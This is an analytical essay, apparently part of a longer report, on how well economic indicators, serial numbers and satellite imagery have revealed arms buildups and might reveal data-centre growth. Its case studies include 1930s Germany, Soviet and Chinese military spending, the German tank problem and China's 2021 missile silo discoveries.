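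People have already completed automated searches for other kinds of facility. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps the world's solar and wind farms and estimates when they were built. It reports that an earlier worldwide search for solar farms took 1 million hours on ordinary processors and 20,000 hours on graphics chips. A hundred such chips could finish the graphics-chip work in just over eight days, so computing power is unlikely to limit a search for data centres. Removing false positives is harder because it takes human labour.

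Agricultural monitoring is a less encouraging comparison. *Cows going global* (Boyda 2026) describes an automated search for large cattle feedlots and dairies that divides the world's land into hundreds of millions of squares. After about a year, the search had covered half of the 30 countries with the highest methane emissions from cattle, and at that pace the other half would take another year. If the number of sites grew 30% a year, about 41% of the sites standing after two years would have been built since the search began. Later updates should be faster because the researchers would already have a trained program and a list of known sites.

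Solar farms and feedlots are also easier to find than data centres, because they look distinctive and their owners have little reason to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual" for now, citing the need for a lot of training data and the difficulty of telling data centres from other industrial buildings. Clymer's classifier and Guthrie and colleagues' results suggest that this is somewhat too pessimistic about whether a program can recognise a data centre in an image it is given, but neither shows that a program can find unknown data centres across a whole country.

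The growth of Epoch AI's database is better evidence that monitoring can keep pace, but it came mainly from people following up news and permits. They already use AI tools to find and search permit records. If AI became good enough to cause explosive growth, it could presumably examine satellite images as well as a trained analyst does, and the number of images checked could rise with computing power. Inspectors would still need permission to enter a suspicious building, and negotiating that could take as long as it does today.

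## What past arms buildups show about economic indicators

Governments estimated each other's arms production long before anyone tracked data centres, and archives or later photographs have sometimes shown how accurate those estimates were. British officials in the 1930s, the CIA during the Cold War and present-day observers of China's military budget have all relied on economic figures. Allied analysts in the Second World War also used serial numbers from captured equipment, and in 2021 researchers found Chinese missile silos in satellite images.

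### Germany in the 1930s

Germany rearmed while recovering from the Depression. Unemployment fell from about six million at the start of 1933 to very little by 1938. Factories would have reopened and workers would have moved to industrial towns during such a recovery even without rearmament.

In March 1935 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that he wished Britain could get figures for German arms spending, which the German government did not disclose. Instead he pointed to Dessau, a centre of the Junkers aircraft works, whose population had grown by 13,000 in a year, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *Churchill warns of German rearmament*. That was 0.02% of Germany's population of nearly 70 million, but more than a tenth of Dessau's. A civilian factory recovering from the Depression could have attracted as many workers, so the figure was evidence of rearmament only because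 Churchill knew that Junkers made aircraft.

Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre, under Desmond Morton, looked for such evidence more systematically. It reported on German aircraft factories jointly with the Air Ministry and studied German arms exports. According to the historian Bennett, Morton supplied detailed economic reports to the committees preparing for war in 1938 and 1939. British planners had correctly assumed since 1934 that they might have to fight Germany by the end of 1939.

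British intelligence agencies were less successful at judging the size of the buildup. They first badly underestimated German rearmament and then wildly overestimated it, according to the publisher's summary of Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy*, the main history of the subject. On the eve of war, the British changed their minds again and decided, largely on faith, that they would win. Other accounts hold that the government understood most aspects of German rearmament.

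The economic recovery probably did not cause most of these errors. Mistaking arms production for ordinary recovery, or the reverse, would have skewed estimates consistently in one direction, but the British underestimated and overestimated German arms production in turn while the German economy kept growing. Wark concludes that even accurate intelligence rarely stops people from believing what they want to believe. The recovery may have made this easier, since the same busy factory could be taken as a sign of recovery or rearmament. The Air Ministry also had a reason to assume large numbers of bombers, because its worst case was a massive bombing campaign that would force Britain to surrender quickly.

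A leaked plan could reveal a buildup without anyone having to work out how much industrial growth was normal. French intelligence seems to have obtained details of a German air ministry programme from January 1934, which called for about 4,000 aircraft over two years.

### China's steady share of GDP

China is the clearest test of a ratio indicator in a growing economy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, 62% more in real terms than in 2016. Spending was 1.7% of GDP in both years, so an analyst who tracked only that share would have seen no buildup. China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run of any country in SIPRI's database. At the last decade's average growth rate of 5.5% a year, it would have grown about fivefold over those 31 years.

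In an economy of this size, rounding can also hide a large change. A ratio reported as 1.7% could be anything from 1.65% to 1.75%, and that range now represents about $20 billion a year, more than Taiwan's 2025 military budget of $18.2 billion.

The table compares China with some other countries, using SIPRI's figures.

| Country | Real change in military spending, 2016 to 2025 | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
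|---|---|---|---|
| China | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Viet Nam | +49% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| India | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Russia | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Poland | +207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

Military spending grew much faster than the economy in Russia, which is at war, and in Germany and Poland, which are rearming in response, so the ratio of military spending to GDP rose in all three. The ratio fell in Viet Nam and India even though their military spending grew substantially. It probably fell in Guyana too. Guyana raised military spending by 16% in 2025 because of its dispute with Venezuela, but its economy grew by over 19%.

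China's growth is clearer when its military spending is compared with that of other countries. World military spending rose by 41% between 2016 and 2025, and China's share of it rose from about 10.4% to 12% at constant prices. American spending rose by only 11%, and the United States went from spending about 4.1 times as much as China in 2016 to 2.8 times as much in 2025. But these comparisons also depend on how much other countries spend. In 2025 alone, the ratio of American to Chinese spending fell from 3.2 to 2.8. Slightly more than half of that drop was due to lower American spending, which fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the defence budget.

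All these figures for China are estimates. Outside analysts have long argued that China's published budget omits some military costs, but they disagree about how much. If the estimates miss the same fraction of spending every year, the true ratio is higher than 1.7% but still flat. If they missed 10% of the true total in 2016 and 30% in 2025, the true ratio would have risen from 1.9% to 2.4%, and spending would have more than doubled. So the flat ratio is good evidence that an open buildup can grow as fast as the economy, but weaker evidence that China did not shift more of its resources to the military.

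### The Soviet Union and the price of weapons

A ratio such as defence spending to gross national product (GNP, a measure of total output similar to GDP) can also change when the military does not. James Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* describes new estimates of Soviet defence spending, in constant 1970 prices, that the CIA published in May 1976.

| Estimate | Before the revision | After the revision |
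|---|---|---|
| Defence spending, 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40 to 50 billion rubles |
| Defence spending, 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55 to 60 billion rubles |
| Growth in defence spending | 3% a year | 4 to 5% a year |
| Defence spending as a share of GNP | Less than 8% | 11 to 13% |

About 90% of the increase in the CIA's ruble estimates of Soviet defence spending came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, rather than from the discovery of more forces. The revision is often described as a doubling of the estimated defence burden.

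In simplified form, the analysts estimated how many of each item the Soviet military bought, multiplied each quantity by its price and divided the total by national output:

defence burden = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …) / GNP

Here *q* is the quantity of each item and *p* its price. If the Soviet Union bought 1,000 tanks and each cost 200,000 rubles instead of the assumed 100,000, correcting the price would double the estimated spending on tanks from 100 million rubles to 200 million without changing the number of tanks. By Noren's figures, changes other than prices and costs raised the 1975 estimate by only 2 to 3 billion rubles, or 6 to 8%. The revision showed that the Soviet Union was devoting more of its resources to its forces than the CIA had thought. It did not alter the CIA's view of the size or capabilities of those forces, and hardly changed its estimate of what they would have cost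 in dollars.

Some critics at the time doubted that prices could explain so much, because the new figures implied a fourfold increase in the estimated cost of Soviet weapons. The revision also damaged confidence in the estimates. A senior Pentagon official told a panel of outside experts that distrust was increasing, particularly about the relation of defence spending to GNP. Meanwhile, better technical intelligence was improving the CIA's knowledge of the forces themselves, and an analyst could have used that knowledge to tell whether the Soviet Union was adding missiles without knowing the correct price of a missile.

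This problem could be much worse during explosive growth, because automation would probably change prices quickly. Suppose an economy grows 35% a year and spends 3% of its output on missiles, while automation halves the price of a missile relative to other goods each year. The country could buy 2.7 times as many missiles each year as the year before while still spending 3% of its output. At the first year's prices, missiles would be 6% of output in the second year and 12% in the third. An analyst would have to choose which prices to use, and would do better to track the number of missiles as well.

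The CIA was also slow to notice when Soviet defence spending departed from its earlier trend. In 1977 it expected this spending to keep growing 4 to 5% a year. A large study in 1981, drawing on more than 40 research projects, concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to pay for programmes already under way. But a review of the estimates in 1982 showed that spending on weapons and equipment had levelled off after 1975. The CIA announced this in 1983, despite considerable resistance from its own senior officials and the Defense Department, while President Reagan was expanding the American military.

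It had therefore taken about seven years to recognise a major change in the country it watched most closely. The change was a slowdown, and officials who expected growth might have noticed an acceleration sooner. But analysts can miss a buildup in the same way if they project an old trend forward and explain away the data that depart from it.

The ratio of military spending to GNP would not have revealed the slowdown in Soviet arms growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that in 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the slowdown had begun even earlier, in 1974. They also estimated that the military's share of GNP had risen from 12–14% in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, because military spending grew faster than the economy, even though weapons purchases were roughly flat for most of that period. Slow economic growth helped to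 raise the Soviet ratio after weapons purchases had stopped growing, whereas fast growth had kept China's ratio level during a buildup.

### Counting German tanks by serial number

During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German production from the serial numbers that manufacturers put on their equipment, without needing price or GDP data.

In an example from Futility Closet's *The German Tank Problem* (2016), the Allies capture five tanks numbered 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89. If Germany numbered its tanks from 1 upwards, it must have made at least 89, and probably more, since the Allies are unlikely to have captured the very last one. The five numbers leave 84 unseen numbers below 89, in five gaps that average 16.8. A reasonable guess is that a gap of about the same size lies above 89, which gives a total of about 106. In general, if the highest of *n* captured numbers is *m*,

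estimated total = *m* + *m*/*n* − 1

The estimate is typically off by about 17% with five captured tanks and 5% with twenty, if every tank is equally likely to be captured. For large totals, these percentages do not depend on how many tanks exist. If Germany had built ten times as many tanks, the same number of captured tanks would have given the same percentage error, although the error in tanks would have been ten times larger.

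The real analysis was harder, as Ruggles and Brodie explain in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947). It began in early 1943 at the American embassy in London, where analysts first studied markings from about 2,000 tyres. For tanks, they collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured logbooks, repair records and other documents. German authorities had allotted blocks of numbers to each manufacturer, but manufacturers did not always use the whole block. For one type of tank, 37% of the numbers in the sample fell in the lowest quarter of a block of 100 and only 18% in the highest quarter. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how many numbers manufacturers had left unused. Gearbox numbers, which ran in one or two unbroken series, later provided a check.

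After the war, the Allies obtained production records from the ministry of Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister. The table compares the ministry's monthly figures with Ruggles and Brodie's and with the combined estimate of British and American intelligence agencies in August 1942.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
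| June 1941 | 244 | about 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | about 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimates of German tank production were wrong by 39%, 10% and 4%, while the conventional estimates were too high by factors of about eight, six and four and a half. The comparison somewhat favors the serial-number analysts, because they began work after August 1942 and had tanks and documents that their predecessors lacked. But the accepted view had hardly improved by the time of their first report. The accepted figure for Germany's total production was about 40,000 tanks, and the report put it at no more than 14,000.

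The conventional estimates depended heavily on a baseline. Analysts projected prewar German production forward using British or American experience, or multiplied the number of German units by the equipment each should have had. Both methods relied on assumptions that nobody could check. Spies and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any figure. Analysts therefore chose figures that seemed reasonable, which meant very high ones after Germany's quick victories in Poland and France.

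The new method could also track fast growth. German tank production rose 2.8-fold between June 1940 and August 1942, or about 61% a year, and the estimates became more accurate over that period. Estimates could also be available quickly. By January 1945 the analysts knew how many Panther tanks Germany had made in November 1944, and their reports on V-2 rockets lagged production by about two weeks.

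Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Western Allies had only two Panther tanks to examine, but these were enough for a close estimate of production. Each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. About 20 of the tyres came from one manufacturer, and their highest mould number was 77, so the formula for estimating a total from serial numbers gives about 80 moulds. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could make in a day, which let analysts estimate production at 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276. The estimate was this close partly by luck, because the analysts had to assume that the tyre makers were working at full capacity and guess how many tyres went to repairs.

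The same approach failed badly in a few cases. It underestimated production of assault guns (turretless armoured vehicles) by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943 because teams in the field had neglected to record their markings. The estimate for V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944 was 18,000, but Germany probably completed no more than 6,000. The analysts had counted parts, which factories continued to produce while a shortage of sheet metal delayed final assembly. The first V-2 estimate was 65% too low because Germany had numbered its experimental rockets in a separate series. Even so, Ruggles and Brodie judge that more than 90% of the estimates were accurate enough to be useful.

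A peacetime monitor could not capture tanks to read their serial numbers, and a careful government could number its equipment at random. After 1940, Germany tried to hide the names of its tank manufacturers by replacing them with codes. But one Krupp factory filed the name off its old nameplate and stamped the code in its place, and analysts could identify other factories because they kept using the same blocks of numbers. A government today might conceal its production more competently, particularly if it knew this history.

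### China's missile silos

In 2021, researchers in the United States used commercial and free satellite images to find three large fields of missile silos under construction in China. *Chinese ICBM Silos*, by Jeffrey Lewis and Eveleth, describes the first field, near Yumen in Gansu province. Eveleth identified 120 sites there, roughly 3 km apart, across about 700 square miles. Each would hold an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The US Defense Department had estimated in 2020 that China had only about 100 of these missiles.

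Eveleth recognised the large shelters over the excavations. Researchers had already seen the same kind of shelter at a missile training area at Jilantai, where parts of a silo were visible outside one of them. Some images of Yumen also showed circular holes before shelters covered them, and trenches connecting groups of ten silos to what may be launch control centres. None of this evidence depended on the growth of China's economy or its military budget.

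The search depended on frequent images of large areas. One high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so viewing the whole field just once would have required more than 20. The company Planet photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of 3 metres, which was sharp enough to show the shelters. Eveleth and Lewis found the field after studying such images for weeks, according to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021).

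The table shows how long after the start of construction the researchers announced each field. The last two announcement dates are from the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

| Field | Construction began | Announcement | Delay | Silos expected or seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | About 15 months | 120 |
| Hami | Start of March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | Nearly 5 months | About 110 |
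| Hanggin Banner | By mid-May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | About 3 months | At least 29 |

Most of the work at Yumen happened after February 2021, so the researchers found the field within about five months of the main construction. They first said that construction began after February, and discovered the earlier work only when they went back through old images. People probably found the two later fields sooner because they knew what to look for. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports that the silos at Hami had the same kind of domes and formed an almost perfect grid, so the size of the finished field could be estimated when only 14 domes were up. Lee, in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, recognised the field at Hanggin Banner in free Sentinel-2 images because its layout resembled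 the known sites.

These delays apply only to public researchers, since intelligence agencies may have known about the fields earlier.

The shelters also changed as construction spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that builders at Yumen extended some short domes by about 20 metres, and that the third field had a different, round type of shelter. An automated search for the original domes might have missed the round shelters. A person who also looked for the spacing and road layout had a better chance of finding them.

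The 120 silos at Yumen are evidence of a large construction programme, but other evidence is needed to tell how many new missiles China has there. In the 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know where to aim. At that ratio, the Yumen silos would contain only about five missiles, rather than 120. Lewis strongly suspects that China is building more silos than missiles, while Eveleth is neutral. China has also previously dug shallow holes disguised as silos.

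Military spending figures would have been a poor way to detect China's silo programme. In 2021, when builders were working on all three silo fields, China's spending grew by less than the 7.4% SIPRI reports for 2025, the largest annual increase in a decade. An analyst who noticed a small rise could not have told whether the money had gone to silos, ships or pay.

### How much weight five cases can bear

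The serial-number analysts and the silo researchers could work without knowing how fast the German or Chinese economy was growing, but they needed access to the right objects or images and some prior knowledge of what they were looking at. If nobody had seen the shelters at Jilantai, those at Yumen might have looked like an odd kind of farm or warehouse. In Dessau, too, the town's growth meant little to someone who did not know about Junkers.

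Economic data can still show what a country is unable to build. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA used its estimates of Soviet industry to check other agencies' forecasts of Soviet weapons. Noren reports that in one case its analysts judged the forecast numbers of fighter aircraft and missiles unrealistically high, partly because the Soviet bloc's electronics industry would have had to expand much more than anyone expected. The Panther estimate also relied on a production limit, since the number of moulds limited the number of tyres. Such limits would be less reassuring during explosive growth. If an electronics industry doubled every year, a forecast that required four times its current capacity would become feasible after two years.

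The record is also too small to establish how often any method works. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. People retell the story of the German tanks because the method worked so well, so these two cases are not a random sample.

Undetected buildups are a more serious gap. Historians can study a hidden programme only if someone eventually finds it, or if a war or a change of government opens the archives. Suppose ten countries built up secretly and rivals detected five in time. If historians later learned about those five but only one of the others, the detection rate would appear to be 83% instead of 50%. Buildups that left few physical traces would be the most likely to stay out of the record, which would make searches for physical traces look more effective than they are. False alarms may be missing too, since an agency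 that investigated a harmless factory had little reason to publish the fact.

None of these economies sustained growth of tens of percent a year. German tank production did grow that fast, but it was one product over two years, in an economy shifting resources from civilian to military use. The silo researchers were searching mostly empty desert, where little else resembled a grid of 120 identical domes. In a boom, similar-looking construction would surround the grid.
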